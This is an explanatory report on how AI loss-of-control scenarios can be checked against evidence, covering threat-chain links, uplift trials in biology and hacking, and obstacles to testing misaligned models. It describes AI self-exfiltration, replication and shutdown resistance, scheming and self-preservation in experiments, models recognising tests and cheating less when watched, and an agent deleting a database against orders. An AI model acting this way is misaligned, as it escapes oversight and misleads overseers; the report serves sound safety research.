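# Which steps of an AI loss-of-control scenario can be checked against real outcomes?

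## What is a loss-of-control threat chain, and what counts as an outcome for one of its links?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably limit, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. The worry is mostly about agents, which are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both call for developers of the most advanced models to assess this risk.

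No catastrophic loss of control has happened so far, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), so nobody can estimate its probability from an accident record. Researchers instead describe how it could happen step by step, and then judge the steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that runs from a single hazard to a concrete harm, with the success or failure of each safeguard as a stage in the chain. A threat chain is a scenario of this kind in which every step, or link, must succeed for the harm to follow. Researchers use this format in the hope that some links can be tested even though the whole chain cannot.

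### The links

The core of the usual chain comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) named it "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn the money into computing power; install its own weights on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. Weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, has a shorter version in which the system acquires computing power, copies its weights to new servers and adapts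 to attempts to shut it down.

With a beginning and an end added to that core, the chain looks like this.

| Link | What has to happen | What would count as an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside limits | An agent does something that its user or developer did not permit | An agent deletes, buys or enters something it had no permission to touch |
| Self-exfiltration | The AI copies its own weights out of its developer's control | The weights turn up on an outside machine, and the AI put them there |
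| Resource acquisition | The AI obtains money, accounts or computing power that nobody granted it | An agent holds funds or a rented server that no person authorised |
| Autonomous replication | The AI sets up working copies of itself on further machines without human help | A copy runs on a machine that no person prepared for it |
| Resisting shutdown | The AI keeps running while people try to stop it | Operators try to remove the copies and fail |
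| Harm | The running copies do serious damage | Deaths, losses or failed services that investigators can trace to the copies |

Not every route uses every link. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer out of their definition so that the threshold would still be meaningful if someone leaked or stole the weights. Self-exfiltration is unnecessary for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it is a real barrier for the most capable closed models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an experiment on self-copying agents, notes that such a closed model would have to take or recreate its weights and might need specialised hardware to run them. It adds that current systems may have no lasting motive to try.

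An agent might also never leave the developer's machines. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, whether on those machines or elsewhere. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether agents used inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. The same three conditions are useful for analyzing any link. An agent must be able to take the step (capability), be inclined to take it without being told (propensity), and be in surroundings that let the step succeed.

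A system can also copy itself without causing harm. *The Closing Window* grants that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale damage. Kinniment and colleagues worried that, given years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, even crude crimes such as ransomware and blackmail could add up.

### What one checked link is worth

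The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have already succeeded. For four links:

P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The vertical bar means "given". Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known use of the formula on AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, from "it will become possible to build the relevant systems" to "the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe". He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. With low-end and high-end numbers for the same premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. All of these inputs are one person's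 judgement, and he describes them as unstable.

A simpler case shows where the spread comes from. Take four links, and suppose experts can only say that each has a chance between 0.1 and 0.9. The product then lies between 0.0001 (0.1⁴) and about 0.66 (0.9⁴), and the top of that range is 6,561 times the bottom. If an experiment fixes one link at exactly 0.8, the range shrinks to between 0.0008 and 0.58, which is still a 729-fold spread.

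Each link contributes a factor of nine to the spread, so settling one divides the spread by nine. But fixing the link at 0.8 only lowered the top of the range from 0.66 to 0.58. If the experiment had put the link at 0.001, the whole chain could not have exceeded about 0.0007, whatever the other three links were. Checking a single link can therefore do much more to rule a chain out than to rule it in. The value of a check also depends on how much people disagreed beforehand. If everyone already puts a link between 0.8 and 0.9, they would learn almost nothing from an expensive experiment on it.

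The example is somewhat unfair to the experts because it sets every link to its worst or best value at once. When Carlsmith sampled the probability of each premise from a range, the spread narrowed a bit. He warned that sampling misses some correlations, and links that share a cause do tend to rise and fall together. He also notes that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may treat the steps as less connected than they are. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each added premise lowers the product. The catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises don't cover, which makes the product a lower bound. But he also points out that using fewer steps can hide how many conditions have to be met. His own three-premise version also came to about 5%, though he did not think this proved much, since he had got used to thinking in six premises.

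Carlucci and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that multiplying steps works tolerably for cyberattacks because that field has a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records to draw numbers from. Loss of control, they say, has no agreed breakdown into measurable steps and no precedent for the catastrophic case, and tests of propensity are too immature to supply inputs. They add that a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event. This last point is a real limit, because the chain describes something like an escape and would not capture a slow erosion of oversight. The other points are reasons to look for outcomes for each link. Without outcomes, the fallback is expert estimates, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) prescribes wherever data are lacking. Chains that start from human misuse have an advantage, because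 one of their links can be measured in uplift trials, which randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI.

### How few scenarios reach a definite outcome

A chain can be checked only if someone has written it down in enough detail, and few people have. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for their Loss of Control Playbook. They counted a passage as a scenario if it described or argued in detail how an AI could bring about some outcome and fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost.

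Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four end in a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The Playbook acknowledges that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

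For this report's purposes, even the label "concrete" overstates how specific the scenarios are, because the test for it covered only the final harm. Stix and colleagues looked at outcomes because most scenarios had several cascading mechanisms, which they found largely impossible to separate consistently. The literature is therefore vaguest about the middle of the chain, which is the part that an experiment or an incident could inform.

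### Which definition, and therefore which outcomes

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition used. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large international panel, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

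Stix and colleagues test these wordings on a real event, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The EU wording, read literally, covers this event because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the International AI Safety Report's wording excludes it because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant impact on the European market, and losing one database hardly meets that standard. They propose three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can contain with great effort and expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in extinction. Of their 12 concrete scenarios,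 eight are Bounded, four are Strict, and none is a Deviation.

Other sources also differ on how much the term covers. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, said that it covers a "very wide spectrum", and on the loosest reading a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails counts. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and the potential for such a loss has existed for a long time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead adopts the narrow 2026 wording, on the grounds that catastrophic emergencies need separate treatment.

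That is sensible for planning an emergency response, but close to useless for collecting evidence, because the first outcome that qualified would be the disaster itself. The loose readings yield plenty of outcomes, but nearly all of them are trivial, and a long list of misbehaving chatbots is little evidence of whether an AI could survive a serious attempt to shut it down.

Scoring each link separately from the chain avoids this problem. The deleted database is an outcome for the first link, acting outside limits, but it is not a case of loss of control or direct evidence about the other five links. Similarly, if an AI copied itself to an outside server and vanished when an engineer switched the server off, that would be an outcome for replication and a failure at resisting shutdown.

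### Five grades of evidence

Outcomes also differ in how they came about. The evidence on any link falls into one of five grades.

1. **Expert judgement only.** Specialists estimate the chance of the link, as Carlsmith did for his premises.
2. **Success when instructed, in a built test.** Researchers tell an AI to take the step in an environment they have made for the purpose.
3. **Uninstructed act in a built test.** The AI takes the step in such an environment although nobody told it to.
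4. **Uninstructed effect on real systems during testing or training.** The developer or tester is still running an exercise, but the effect lands on something real.
5. **Uninstructed effect in ordinary use.** The AI takes the step while doing normal work for normal users.

Grades 4 and 5 are field outcomes, meaning things that happened to real systems or people and not just inside a built test.

Grade 2 measures what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented server and phishing a student who had agreed to be a target. When a model refused a task, human overseers overrode the refusal. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Those scores date from 2023 and don't measure the models of late 2026, but one caveat still applies. The results did not set an upper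 limit on the risk, because better tools or further training could have produced a stronger agent from the same model. A failure at grade 2 therefore counts against a link only to the extent that the testers tried hard to make the agent succeed.

At grade 3, the problem is the design of the test scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues that placed 16 models in crisis scenarios where they faced shutdown. Models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenarios gave them no harmless way to protect their goals, so the experiment may have measured problem-solving as much as any drive to survive.

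Grade 4 removes the doubt about whether the effect was real, but the testers still chose the task and the safeguards, so its frequency may not match that in normal work. Grade 5 removes that doubt too, because the incidents happen in ordinary use. However, they reach the public one at a time, usually without a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong, so they show that a step can happen but not how often. A high grade also does not mean that the event was grave, as the wiped database, which is grade 5, shows.

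Uuk and colleagues graded the research differently, by the quality of each study. They scored 19 studies on eight properties that loss-of-control scenarios rely on, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their search for studies ended in August 2025, and nearly all the studies it found would be grade 2 or 3. No study scored high on external validity, which is whether its findings carry over to the real world. They rated most properties "weakly plausible", a term they use to describe the state of the evidence, not a probability. They rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because the two available studies had conflicting results. They did not combine the eight ratings into a figure for loss of control as a whole, because no validated model specifies how the properties fit together.

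## How do trials with human volunteers test a misuse chain?

Researchers have made more progress in studying harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI's help. In this kind of scenario, called a misuse chain, the AI needs no aims of its own. Someone decides to cause harm, gets hold of an AI model and the necessary materials, does the technical work, and releases the result, such as a pathogen or ransomware. An uplift trial estimates how likely people are to succeed at the technical work with and without AI, assuming they try and have the materials. The uplift is the difference between the two probabilities.

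### How the design works

To measure uplift, a trial randomly assigns who gets AI. If people chose for themselves, the AI users might be keener or better at biology to begin with. With random assignment, any other differences between the groups are due to luck, and statisticians can work out how big a difference luck is likely to produce. The group without AI, called the control arm, shows what people manage with a search engine alone. A novice growing a virus with a chatbot's help is little evidence of uplift if other novices do it just as often using videos.

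Other parts of the design keep researchers from biasing the results. They pre-register the main outcome, meaning they record it in a public registry in advance, so that they can't measure twenty things and report only the one that came out well. In a blinded trial, the people scoring the results don't know which group a sample came from.

An uplift trial is still a built test, so it counts only as grade 2 evidence. What it adds is the control arm.

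### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

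Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. Together they model reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. All participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to an arm, and the organisers then blocked LLMs for the control arm. The LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off, so those filters can't explain the result.

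The blinding was unusually careful. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants, and two couriers mixed the samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. The team did lower the success threshold for virus production after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which arm.

Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control arm (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the LLM arm about 76% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, gives the rates for each task.

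| Task | Internet only | Internet plus LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the LLM arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant (80% against 63%), but that comparison leaves out those who quit, so random assignment protects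 it less against bias.

The table also shows why the links of a chain need conditional probabilities. Multiplying the control arm's three core success rates (55%, 18% and 12%), as if the steps were independent, predicts that 1.2% of participants would finish all three. The actual figure was 6.6%, more than five times as high. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and someone who is good at one task is probably good at the next.

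### What the interval rules out

The LLM arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true control rate is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. By the usual standard, the trial rules out AI having tripled a novice's chance of finishing, but not AI having doubled or halved it.

The interval is this wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

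Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. The pooled estimate describes a single task, not the whole sequence, and the team added the analysis afterwards. A modest benefit seems the most likely explanation, but the trial alone can't rule out no benefit.

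### Why people had expected more

By mid-2025 LLMs were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's result before it was known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median guess was that 12% of volunteers would finish without LLMs and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, guessing 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, but their guesses of 8% and 16% were still too high.

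Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests overstate what a novice can get from a model. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Some participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of those in the LLM arm never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, and participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. These results fit the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by watching and doing.

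The models also gave bad advice, especially on cloning, where they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that LLMs often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found frequent wrong advice. They report that a 2026 model recommends the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones.

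Which explanation is right matters because better chatbots would lower the barrier slowly if it was poor manual skill, but each new model lowers it if it was bad advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lab inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the control arm managed cell culture, which was supposed to be hard for novices because it depends on tacit knowledge.

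### Where AI did help novices

The results were very different for biology done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

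Novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate in the study, which is a big effect. The study's headline figure is "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. If AI had also multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16 in the laboratory study, about 17 people in the LLM arm would have finished instead of four. The difference can't be due to the models, since both studies used ones from roughly the same months of 2025.

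The more likely reason is that the model's output can serve as the answer to a written problem. Participants could copy it, and often would have scored higher if they had, because the models alone frequently outscored the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice, and may not discover a mistake until days later. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot with Los Alamos staff who had never worked in a wet lab, was based on the same idea, that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. The scoring also differed, because Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question, while the main laboratory outcome required success at three hard tasks.

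The one exception in the computer study was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the literature search, where AI would have helped most. But model refusals and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions make the result hard to interpret. The design was also looser than the laboratory trial's, because the ten participants who answered the written questions alternated between having AI and not having it and were not randomly assigned.

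The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reports a similar result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) puts the odds of a non-expert writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus at 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone. The Institute adds that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM, and that those who used it more succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that heavier use made no difference. But nobody assigned the amount of use at random, so the heavier users in the Institute's studies may just have been more persistent.

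### The cyber trial

The UK AI Security Institute also commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial on hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested 157 people, half of them with AI, between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants ranged from novices to technical users. They worked through three practice attacks, each a sequence of challenges to complete from start to finish.

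Most of the uplift estimates for completing an attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical users. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI seems to have helped them start more than it helped them finish. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. At least some of the AI's safeguards were therefore working, so the trial may understate what a person could do with a model that has none.

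These results were out of date within weeks. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, attempted the same challenges using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The volunteers, who had eight hours and a chatbot, had been limited mainly by their own skill, and the agent mostly removed that limit.

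Practice targets have no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need them. Even so, by April the trial was a poor guide to what a novice could do. Biology has not had such an abrupt change, partly because a person usually still has to do the lab work.

### From a trial to a risk estimate

A trial result covers one link, so it needs a model of the rest of the chain before it says anything about harm. The AI risk organisation SaferAI has built the most detailed public one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, it multiplies four factors:

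expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. They break the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics real attackers use. For each step, they first estimate a baseline without AI from threat intelligence, past attacks and expert review. To check the review, SaferAI sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and the expert objected to all three.

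SaferAI then estimates how AI changes each factor. It asks experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with that AI would be to succeed at a given step. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine scenarios and revised their answers after a discussion. For estimates across all the scenarios, the team experimented with LLMs playing the part of experts. A simulation then draws values repeatedly from all the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

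2025 AI raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor drove the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given how much of the input is judgement.

In a hypothetical risk model, ten groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. If a trial finds that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the expected loss rises to $28 million. At 2.6 times, the top of the laboratory trial's interval, it rises to $52 million. If AI also leads ten more groups to try, these losses double, but no uplift trial would measure that effect. In SaferAI's study, experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chances of success, so a trial would narrow the estimates that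 were already the least disputed.

SaferAI uses benchmark scores instead of trial results as inputs to its model because trials are expensive and apply only to the AI models tested. Benchmark scores can lead to overestimates. In the laboratory trial, people who knew how well LLMs did on biology tests expected about five times as many successes in the LLM arm as there were. The cyber results show that a trial can lead to underestimates once people have a better way of using the same technology. Trials also need a baseline without AI, which a loss-of-control chain doesn't have.

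For biology, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how much the trial mattered. The median estimated probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% after. When the forecasters imagined a repeat in which 25% of the LLM arm succeeded against 5% of the control arm, a fivefold uplift, the median rose only to 0.7%. A forecaster could reach such an answer by assuming that about a third of the risk comes from novices who need the help, and the rest from trained people and laboratory accidents.

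### Is a novice the right person to test?

Some critics think these trials test the wrong people. Trained users know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model well before novices do. If regulators wait until novices succeed in a trial, they will learn of the danger late. Past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a US Army biodefence researcher.

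The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could be true if nearly all novices would fail to build a real weapon. The argument also assumes that the one-in-a-million rate is the same for both groups.

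The evidence on who gains more from AI is thin. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices. In the RAND trial, however, novices gained more, at least on the easiest attack. Luca Righetti of METR, a co-author of the laboratory trial, calls for pilot studies with experts to begin now, but warns that they will be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is difficult to define. Experts also vary a great deal, but a study could account for this by comparing each expert's performance on one task with AI and a matched task without it.

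The tasks are another weak point because ethics requires them to be harmless. The virus in the laboratory trial can't replicate by itself and is generally easier to make than influenza. The organisers also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the steps as separate exercises. These choices probably made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. Most of the forecasters thought that success at the stand-in tasks would correlate closely with the ability to build an influenza virus, but this is expert judgement rather than a measurement.

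Trials are also too slow to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies do before each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the price of a leading biology benchmark, and he sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. His plan only works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which is not possible once anyone can download the weights.

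More frequent trials would still leave out the decision to attack and the release of the weapon. No ethics board would approve a study that gave volunteers a reason to kill people and measured how many agreed to do it. Records of past incidents can partly fill that gap for cyberattacks. Biological attacks have been so rare that the record gives little more than an upper limit on how often people have tried and succeeded, and it comes from years when would-be attackers had no capable AI to help them.

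## Why can a misaligned AI not be put through the same trial?

In a misuse chain, a person supplies the intent to do harm, whereas a loss-of-control chain starts with a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims or habits differ from what its developers wanted. Researchers can't run the laboratory trial in the same form for misaligned AIs. They would have to put misaligned AIs in one arm and well-behaved ones in the other, give both the same opportunities to escape, and count how many did. Each part of that design is unworkable for a different reason.

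### A thousand runs of one subject

The laboratory trial had 153 participants, who differed in patience, background and manual skill. AI researchers have only a few models to study. They can run one model a thousand times, and the runs will vary because its output is partly random. But every run starts from the same weights, and so the same dispositions.

Statisticians have the same problem when they survey many pupils from a handful of schools. They correct for it with a standard formula:

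effective sample size = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per model − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from differences between models. Suppose researchers run five models 200 times each and ρ is 0.2. The thousand runs then provide about as much information as 25 independent subjects. Running each model a million times would not raise that number above 25, so the only way to learn more is to add models. Adding models helps less than it seems to, because models from one developer share much of their training.

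Researchers need many models to learn what causes misalignment, or whether the next model will have it, but a developer deciding whether to release one model needs to test only that model. If it does nothing wrong in 1,000 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour on such tasks is probably below 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 incidents.

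Shared weights also affect the danger itself, because if one copy of a model would take a harmful step in certain circumstances, most other copies in the same circumstances probably would too. People vary more, and very few would ever carry out a mass killing.

### Assigning the fault

The organisers of an uplift trial can assign access to AI, but nobody can assign misalignment in the same way, because it is a property of the trained weights. Researchers could compare better-behaved existing models with worse-behaved ones, but the two groups would also differ in skill, size and developer. An uplift trial would have the same flaw if volunteers chose whether to use AI. The alternative is to train a fault into a model on purpose.

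The control arm is difficult for a related reason. It is easy to picture the same person without a chatbot, but a model without the fault would need identical training minus whatever caused the fault. Developers often don't know the cause, and the training responsible may also have taught the model useful skills. An earlier version of the model is easier to get, but it may behave better only because it isn't capable enough to misbehave.

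### An outcome that nobody can permit

Nobody can let an AI escape to find out whether people could catch it, so researchers studying loss of control need stand-ins, as the biology trial did when it used a harmless virus. They build a simulated network or bank account and watch what the agent does there.

Using a harmless stand-in has little effect on a test of skill, since a volunteer who knows that the virus is safe still has to grow it. But it can ruin a test of willingness, because someone who breaks into a bank vault they know is a prop may not be willing to rob a real bank.

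*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Instructing an AI to misbehave makes it try, so the trial tests its capability but not its propensity, which is whether it would try without being told to. The volunteers in the uplift trials were also following instructions, but this didn't matter because the attacker in a misuse chain has already decided to attack. In a loss-of-control chain, whether the AI would try is the main thing in dispute.

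Some researchers give the AI a goal and let it choose the means. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task and could secretly pursue something else. They treat a setup as a test of propensity only if it contains no long-term goal and no hint. The five models they tested schemed at a non-trivial rate in those setups, and all five schemed at high rates when given a goal such as self-preservation. A model told to preserve itself is partly following instructions when it schemes.

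The scheming rates also don't apply to ordinary use. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it while they were building the benchmark. This is a sensible way to find situations worth studying, but it makes scheming more common in the test than in a random sample of office work.

### Subjects that recognise the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which was already making results hard to trust in 2025. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's output so often mentioned being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month earlier, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) had described training that cut o3's rate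 of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded the results.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models had to sort 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

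Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. This measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it thinks about being tested without being asked, or acts on that thought. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, but the model did not always state it.

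Recognising a test matters little unless it changes how a model behaves. In June Anthropic reported that recognition had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5. In November *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a larger effect. The experiment added one line to a task on which Anthropic's models tended to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

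A test can overstate a model's misbehaviour as well as understate it, so researchers can't treat every result as a minimum. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

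The models' success seems to have depended on which test they thought they were taking. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. It succeeded only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the test cases and real cases only approximately, and that they tested only six models.

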